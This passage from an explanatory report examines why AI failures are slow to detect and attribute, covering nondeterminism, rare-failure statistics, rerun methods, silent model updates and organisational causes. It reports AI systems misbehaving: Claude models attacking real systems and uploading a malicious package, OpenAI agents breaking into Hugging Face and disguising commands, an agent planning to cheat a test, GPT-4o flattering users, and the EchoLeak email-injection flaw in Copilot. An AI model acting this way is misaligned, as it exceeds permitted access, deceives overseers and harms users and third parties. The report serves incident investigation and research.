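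Developers of widely used serving software soon adopted the method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Estimates of how much determinism slows serving vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing determinism forced a whole batch through the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. This slowdown may explain why operators largely confine deterministic computation to debugging and verification. *EigenAI* (2026), by contrast, reports that its own deterministic system adds only about 1.8% to response time on fixed hardware and software.

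*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to make answers reproducible than batch invariance, which cut throughput by up to 74% in the paper's tests. The system processes each new prompt separately, then pads every later batch to one fixed size so that the fast standard routines keep adding numbers in the same order. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant computation. It also ties the random draws to each request, so a provider that stores the random seed can reproduce an answer even above temperature zero. Answers are not guaranteed to match across different hardware, number formats or versions of the underlying routines. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and memory cache must also behave consistently.

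Much of the variation inside the model is therefore an engineering choice. A provider can reproduce a past answer if it pays the extra cost of running the model deterministically and stores the exact input, seed and software version. But determinism doesn't make a failure easier to find. If a deterministic model fails on one prompt in 10,000, it will fail on that prompt every time, but someone still has to come across the prompt.

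### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure has probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Yet a service that handles ten million requests a day would produce the failure about 1,000 times a day.

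| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of one sighting | Failures a day at ten million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost none | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 | 10 |

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can establish. If n runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this is about 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at ten million daily requests.

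Checking a repair is just as demanding. An engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate has fallen below 1 in 10,000. If the repair only halves the rate, detecting the change takes roughly 470,000 runs each of the old and new versions, based on the formula for comparing two groups in the section on diffuse causation.

These figures assume that the test runs resemble the runs that failed, but small differences can greatly change the failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If an engineer reconstructs a prompt from a customer's memory and the new wording fails 100 times less often, confirming the failure takes 100 times as many runs.

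Researchers put 313 harmful requests to several models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each of them once, always choosing the most probable token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Testing each request only once would miss nearly all of these failures.

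Nondeterminism probably doesn't explain a delay of months when the outputs are short answers. At the speed of He's standard test, one graphics processor could generate 30,000 answers from a small model in about 13 minutes, although someone would still need a reliable way to check them. Agents are much slower. In a set of incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each Claude run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours a run, 30,000 complete reruns would take 300,000 hours. A large developer could run many at once, but at great expense.

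### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Developers can sometimes predict a failure before it appears. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a given bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment.

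To do this, they convert each prompt's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it. To predict the riskiest of 90,000 prompts, for example, they find the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

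When Jones and colleagues forecast risks among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for predicting the riskiest misuse prompt, 72% did. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer about a failure that its tests haven't produced, but they depend heavily on a few prompts. They also assume that the deployment receives the same kinds of prompts as the test, and the researchers checked them only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test.

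Angell and colleagues instead estimate the risk for a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, which produces harmful answers much more often. They then sample answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, p and q are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and unsafe models, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With 500 samples, the method can estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly.

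Later work addresses rarer failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from altered models, and notes that even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times if a billion people ran agents continuously. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates risk across prompts without access to a model's internals.

These methods could help a provider confirm a complaint about a known type of harm. They are less useful for a failure that nobody has imagined, because the analyst must specify which behaviour to count. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside investigators often lack.

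### Other faults that do not repeat

Software failures that vanish on a second attempt long predate language models. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed failures in a commercial computer system and noted that faults in working software are often "soft", or transient. For example, a program might fail only when two operations happen to access the same data in a particular order. Gray's remedy was to let a backup process take over, which works because the fault probably won't recur. This keeps the service running but leaves the cause unexplained. Chatbot users do something similar when they ask for a new answer and carry on, and the provider may never hear about the bad answer.

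Investigators also explain air crashes without reproducing them, by combining wreckage, maintenance records and flight recordings with tests of individual parts. The quality of the record affects how long this takes. American investigators needed four and a half years to explain why a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. Its flight recorder had not stored the position of the rudder, which turned out to be central to the explanation.

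These precedents weaken the claim that nondeterminism makes AI failures uniquely hard to explain. Investigators do not need to reproduce a failure exactly if they have enough evidence about the original event. They can also return an AI model to a moment before the failure and let it continue hundreds of times, which is not possible in a crash inquiry.

### Rerunning from a recorded point

To test a suspected cause, an investigator picks a point in the transcript shortly before the failure, lets the model continue from there many times, and records how often the failure recurs. The investigator then removes or changes the suspected cause, reruns the model many times from the same point, and compares the two failure rates. A clear difference is evidence that the suspected cause matters.

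Rerunning an agent from late in the transcript also saves a lot of work. The agent might fail in one of 10,000 runs started from the beginning of a task, but in half of those started from the step just before the failure.

Anthropic used this method in an assessment published on 9 September 2026. During cybersecurity tests, its Claude models had attacked real systems while their written reasoning often described the targets as simulated. One research model stopped attacking a company after recognising the company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the runs, so the original transcript alone could have led a reader to conclude wrongly that the model reliably stopped once it knew a target was real. The model never stopped when the company's details looked fake, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its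 reasoning that the situation was real.

By the same two-group formula, an investigator needs roughly 135 runs per condition to distinguish a rate of 5.5% from zero, and nearly 80,000 to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

Reruns can also test a model's explanation of its own behavior. In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its researchers later reran Claude Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading a malicious software package, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic concluded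 that in July it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

In another test, the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were within the task's scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when three of its own turns came in between, and in none when there was no reminder. Seeing this pattern required comparing multiple runs.

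Rerunning a failed task requires a control, because the agent may succeed on a second attempt regardless of what the investigator changes. Canale and Soulis therefore compare each correction with a "paired placebo", in which they restore the run to the same point and replay the agent's original action. They run each version five times and subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's. Of the 13 models they tested at suggesting corrections, the best raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any of them.

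Those results come from favourable cases, because the researchers kept only failures in which replaying the original action led to success at most 20% of the time. This excluded the intermittent failures that are hardest to diagnose. Five runs per version would also be far too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

### When the record is incomplete

A rerun's reliability depends on how accurately the investigator can reconstruct the original situation. The investigator can give the agent stored responses from websites and tools while it repeats its original actions, but no stored response exists once it does something different. Anthropic used another Claude model to simulate the missing responses, and acknowledged that these couldn't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Its reruns also began partway through the incidents, so harmful behaviour earlier in the transcript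 may have encouraged more of it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved, but because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the model might not misbehave again. If the model behaves well in a replay, the safeguard may have worked or the failure may not have recurred by chance. Distinguishing between these explanations takes repeated runs with and without the safeguard.

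Even a developer's own records can have gaps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that most transcripts were missing a small amount of the agent's activity. None had timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The agents had also used a shared message board before the main incident, but OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the affected software.

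Investigators can estimate a missing timestamp, but they can't replay an agent's response to a message that no longer exists. When hundreds of agents influence one another, accurately rerunning one may require the messages and timing of many others.

Outside investigators usually start with less access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and see complete transcripts or environments. Public incident databases rarely offer this level of access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat a test by skipping some of the checks. News reports of incidents would seldom include this kind of evidence.

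Someone harmed by a chatbot may have only a screenshot, without the operator's hidden instructions, the temperature setting or the earlier messages. Rerunning the visible question then measures the failure rate of a somewhat different prompt, perhaps on a model the provider has since changed.

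## Model updates as a reason for delay

AI products often change between a failure and its investigation, so an investigator who reruns the failure may be testing a different system. Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends a wrong dose in March and the hospital investigates in June. The chatbot has the same name and looks the same, but the provider may have retrained the model, rewritten its instructions or moved it to different hardware. If the chatbot now gives the right dose, the investigator can't tell whether the complaint was mistaken, the failure is rare or an update fixed it. An update can also introduce a new fault, which may lead the investigator to the wrong cause.

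### What can change, and who can see it

Any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour counts as a model update. Retraining is only one kind.

| What changes | Example | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The provider trains the model to sound friendlier | The provider |
| System instructions, the hidden text placed before a user's message | A new rule limits the length of answers | Whoever wrote them, either the provider or the deployer |
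| Routing | A busy service sends some requests to a smaller model | The company running the service |
| Numerical precision | A host stores the weights in fewer bits to save money (quantisation) | The host |
| Serving software and hardware | A new compiler rounds numbers differently | The host |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks some questions about drugs | Whoever runs the filter |
| Retrieval data | A company replaces the documents its chatbot searches | The deployer, or the owner of an outside source |
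| Tools | A booking system starts returning dates in a new format | The tool's owner, and perhaps the deployer |

Often no single party can see every part of an AI system. A company that buys access through a reseller may control its own documents and tools but know little about the rest. Changes to the system instructions alone can cause incidents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three cases in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

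Developers who use a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests, can often choose between a fixed version and an alias. A fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, has a date in its name and should always lead to the same model. An alias, such as gpt-4o, leads to whichever version the provider currently chooses, and the provider can switch versions without any change in the customer's code. Users of consumer apps rarely get a fixed version. By May 2025, a year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates to it there under the same name.

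Even when a customer requests a specific model version, the provider may serve a different model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found the switch by testing and confirmed it in Together AI's public change log. A customer who had not read the log would have continued to record the wrong model in its files.

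### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models at the same time. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account. None of the faults involved a deliberate change to a model.

| Fault | Main dates | Requests affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
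| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Some to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token |

The routing error affected few requests for more than three weeks. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and their share peaked two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted in Anthropic's programming tool. On Amazon's cloud service the share never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so one customer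 could get several poor answers in a row while another, using the same model, saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores the final answer can therefore miss the problem. The faults also produced different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that this "created a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no clear way to link online complaints to recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately make the connection.

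Anthropic's internal privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround written in December 2024 for a different symptom had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the fault there.

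The first fixes came between 2 and 4 September, about four weeks after the routing error began but only eight to ten days after the other two faults. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the faults on 9 September. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Outsiders depended on the company's willingness to publish it, and Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

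Part of the delay looks like an ordinary engineering failure. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was most interested in the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic has since said it will continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers, a kind of monitoring other online services have long used. But an AI service is harder to monitor than a payment system, for example, because a degraded answer can look much like an ordinary bad one.

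### The Claude Code changes of 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, although this time neither the weights nor the API changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model:

- **4 March.** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
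- **26 March.** An update was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it went on clearing reasoning at every later turn, and Claude lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- **16 April.** A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations included one on which scores fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

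Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The 26 March bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated changes then made it hard for staff to reproduce. One was an internal experiment, and the other altered how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, and for part of that time Anthropic's engineers were examining a different system from the one failing for customers. The company has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

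Outsiders had even less information. By 14 April the complaints were national news, reported in Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described a rival theory that Claude had not declined and users had grown used to what once impressed them. When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting. By the time the article appeared, the company had already reversed that setting and fixed the separate reasoning bug. It published its full account on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

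Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product, but two more changes with different symptoms followed before the company explained all three together.

### Sudden changes and partial ones

OpenAI recognised within days that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

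OpenAI had not announced the update, so users did not know to look for a change. Its tests before release had also not caught the flattery. The model did well on standard evaluations, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no evaluation measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

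GPT‑4o's sycophancy was noticed soon after release partly because so many people encountered it at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, with a single default personality. Users could compare their experiences and find that they were all seeing the same behaviour. Excessive flattery is also easy for a layperson to recognise, unlike a subtle fall in coding quality.

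A partial change is harder to see because normal answers dilute the faulty ones. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of faulty ones. The formula for comparing two groups, from the section on diffuse causation, gives the number of requests needed before and after the change:

| Share of requests affected | Overall complaint rate | Requests needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
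| 100% | 10% | About 100 |
| 16% | 2.4% | 1,300 |
| 0.8% | 1.07% | 310,000 |

The two smaller shares are the shares of requests affected by Anthropic's routing error at its peak and at its start. A customer sending 1,000 requests a day could detect the error at its peak share in little more than a day, but would need ten months at its starting share.

A large provider handles 310,000 requests quickly, but a rise from 1.00% to 1.07% is easy to miss among the normal weekly changes in complaints. It would do better to sort complaints by server. Requests to the faulty servers would then show the full rise from 1% to 10%, and about 100 requests each from the faulty and healthy servers would be enough to detect it. Customers can't do this, because they don't know which server answered them.

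### How an outsider can detect a silent change

Someone without access to the provider's systems can test whether a model has changed by sending the same prompts on two dates, or to two services that claim to offer the same model, and collecting many answers from each. Answers vary from run to run, so a single difference proves little. The tester therefore uses a *two-sample test* to check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. To do this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and measure the difference after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

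Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version for language models. They measured the distance between two systems as:

distance = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers to the same prompt from one system, q and q′ are two from the other, k counts the positions at which a pair of answers matches, and E is the average. If the systems are the same, answers match as often between them as within each one, so the distance is zero. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two would be flagged by chance if all 31 matched.

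Later methods cost less or detect smaller changes. *Log-probability tracking* repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x" and checks whether the probabilities of its possible first tokens have changed. These probabilities contain much more information than the token itself, but only 23% of the working services that Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

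Their 2026 method needs only the text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. Suppose a change raises one of two tied scores by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 51.2%, by the temperature formula in the section on nondeterminism, and a tester would need about 25,000 answers from each date to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, which a handful of answers can reveal.

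Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a service has completely replaced the model it claims to offer. They ask the service to make five simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, 50 times each, and compare its preferences with a stored record from the genuine model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers and strings, and can also detect a service that replaces the model for only some requests.

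| Test | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (2024) | Detects a typical alteration 77.4% of the time with about 10 answers per prompt | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking (2025) | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Border inputs (2026) | AUC of 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Zhang and colleagues' test (July 2026) | Detects replacement of 30% of requests 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms, for selected pairs of models | Depends on the pair |
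| Miao and colleagues' test (October 2026) | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score on the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rows are not directly comparable, because replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than retraining it slightly. In a direct comparison on small alterations, the 2024 test reached an AUC of only 0.67 and cost $146 a year. The 99.5% figure is also weak evidence about false alarms, because Miao and colleagues average over 16 cases and only one is an honest service. A 5% false-alarm rate would lower the average by just 0.3 percentage points.

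False alarms are a practical problem because services can differ for legitimate reasons. Miao and colleagues found that changing a setting can be enough to trigger their test. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing a service with a single reference copy mistakes ordinary deployment choices for substitution. It accepts a method only if it flags each honest provider no more than 10% of the time, a limit that would still be too high for someone making an accusation.

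Field results give a rough idea of how often the system under examination has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes come at random times, the chance of at least one is 19% over three months and 58% over a year. They also tested 53 services with border inputs and found lasting changes on 8 of them in 23 days. At that rate, the chance over three months would be about 45%. Both samples lean towards cheap or open-weight models, and most of the detected changes have no official confirmation, so the figures may not hold for the best-known products.

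These tests would not have solved Anthropic's problem in early August 2025. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, an audit of 250 requests would have included about two affected answers, and had a 13% chance of including none. The tests also can't establish what changed or whether the change did any harm. Most importantly, they require answers from before the change, so someone who starts looking only after an incident can't use them unless someone else kept a sample.

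### Fixed versions, change logs and preserved weights

Providers could avoid much of the delay that model updates cause by storing the weights, instructions, settings and software behind each release. A company investigating a March incident in June could then run the version that was in use in March. Updates would delay attribution only where this material is missing.

Some fixed versions seem to be stable. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 services, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per service per year, about half the average they found across all providers. When the researchers asked about suspected changes at other companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, which host models, declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer.

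However, a fixed version name usually covers only the weights. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 affected its API as well as its apps, so a customer who had specified an exact version of Sonnet 4 could still have reached a misconfigured server. Running a copy of the weights would not have reproduced any of the Claude Code faults of 2026. A dated record of changes to the product helped in that case.

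A record of updates can even make an incident easier to trace. A fault that starts with an update has a definite first day, so an investigator who sees complaints rise on 29 August can begin with whatever changed on or just before that date. In 2025, Anthropic knew about both the rise in complaints and the change but did not connect them. A gradual release is even more useful. If half of users get an update a week before the rest, the provider can compare the two groups over the same days, when normal drift affects both equally. Outsiders, though, are less likely to notice a change that reaches only some users. A gradual release therefore speeds up detection only if the provider compares the groups and measures the right thing. OpenAI ran such a comparison before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update, but it measured users' approval and took that as a good sign.

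After withdrawing that update, OpenAI said it would announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. Anthropic promised tighter controls on changes to Claude Code's instructions and gradual releases for any change that might reduce quality. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models, and its policy at the time gave customers at least 60 days' notice. A customer who recognises an incident after a model is retired would need Anthropic's help to test it again.

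Preserved weights are of little use to outside investigators who can't run them. In one of the 2026 agent incidents, for example, outside investigators could not query the model because its developer had quarantined it. The weights are also only part of the evidence. To reproduce a bad answer from a hospital's chatbot, an investigator might need the provider's model, the hospital's instructions and documents, and a third company's filter settings, all as they were when the chatbot gave the answer.

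## The view that organisations, not AI, cause the delay

Some people think most of the delay comes from companies' decisions about whether to keep such evidence, who reads it and whom to tell. They argue that AI incidents come to light slowly because nobody was monitoring the system, someone saw a warning and did not pass it on, or the people who knew feared being sued. They add that AI should make incidents easier to investigate, since a computer can store and search a record of nearly everything an agent did.

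### How warnings get lost

Systems safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex organisations. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one of its main methods, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It represents an organisation as layers of controllers, such as an operator who controls a machine, a manager who supervises the operator, and a regulator who supervises the company. Each controller sends instructions to the layer below, receives feedback from it, and acts on an understanding of what is happening there. Accidents occur when this control breaks down, for example because late feedback leaves a controller with a wrong understanding. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to organisations that use AI.

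In these terms, a detection delay is a delay in feedback. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files on a Monday, and the system records the deletion at once. On Tuesday an automatic alert goes to a shared inbox. An engineer opens it on Friday and assumes that the customer asked for the deletion. The customer complains three weeks later. The delay would have been the same if a human contractor had deleted the files.

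*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that borrows the title of Leveson's best-known book, describes loss of control over AI as a process that unfolds over time, rather than a single moment. If so, an organisation usually has several chances to notice a problem. How often it looks can matter more than how carefully. Suppose a company reviews its logs every R days, and each review has an independent chance c of recognising a given incident. The incident waits R/2 days on average for the first review, and each failed review adds another R days:

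average detection delay = R/2 + R × (1 − c)/c

A quarterly review that catches 90% of incidents gives an average delay of 55 days, while a daily check that catches only half gives an average of a day and a half. Both figures assume that each new check has a fresh chance of catching an incident that earlier checks missed. If a monitor isn't set up to detect a certain kind of failure, it will miss that failure every day.

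The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful than Leveson about controlling complex systems. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, he argued that such systems produce "normal accidents", which even flawless management cannot prevent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the idea to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Perrow's argument is about prevention, but managers may still be able to quickly notice an accident they could not have prevented.

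### What the 2026 incidents add

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that security practitioners largely blamed the 2026 agent incidents on companies that had neglected basic precautions. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* takes this position in its title. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. One of those conditions was OpenAI's failure to notice or act on warnings, which Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

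Perhaps the best evidence for the organisational view comes from the aftermath of the Hugging Face case. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The old incidents had not become any easier to find, so the most likely explanation is that people had started to look. The Medicare case came to light in the same way. However, some companies may have already known about their incidents and kept quiet, in which case the delay was in notification. Searching old records would also miss any incidents that the records don't reveal.

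Security institutions have also handled AI incidents through existing procedures. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has an ordinary entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the FBI, and Services Australia reported the Medicare case to the national cyber intelligence agency. According to *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, a summary by the software vendor RadarFirst, the US standards agency NIST also places monitoring AI systems within the normal cycle of incident management.

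These procedures took a long time to build. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a student's experiment that got out of control, disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts that a scientist at Berkeley was warning others within about three hours of the first failures, but that the defence depended on a few people who knew one another's phone numbers. Five weeks later, Carnegie Mellon University announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) with four part-time staff. A working international network took until about 2005 to build, and a study by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke found that the main difficulty was trust between organisations, not technology.

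AI companies and their victims have no equivalent network. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it went to the FBI, and it found out only when OpenAI came forward. A better monitor at Hugging Face might have caught the intrusion sooner, but it could not have shown whose agents were responsible. This part of the attribution delay comes from the lack of arrangements between companies.

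### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company that finds an incident may have to pay for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that organisations are unsure what liability they take on when they document and share incident data, and that this can discourage full reporting. The same uncertainty could discourage a company from searching for incidents at all, because a record of a known fault could help anyone who later sues.

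In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader account of these incentives. They treat AI as a tool that people can control with familiar methods. Audits check a system before and during use, monitoring alerts staff to unexpected behaviour, circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege" gives it only the access it needs. Developers and deployers are mainly responsible for using these methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to give them enough reason to do so in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. They acknowledge that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety while other people bore the consequences.

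Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of this argument after the 2026 incidents. They now say that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They maintain that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The company's failure to adopt those controls strengthens their diagnosis but weakens their earlier expectation that market forces would often be enough. They also say that 30-year-old security methods will not suffice. In their view, controlling more capable agents will require new research, and companies will have to reorganise so that their staff use the results.

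In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that attributing harm to social media, which runs on AI, is "extremely hard" and that the research is inconclusive. When a car crashes, by contrast, people can usually tell fairly easily whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. A company has little commercial reason to search for harm that nobody can trace to it, so weak incentives are partly a result of difficult attribution. Slow, scattered harms can therefore lead to the neglect that the organisational view blames for the delay.

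### Horizon

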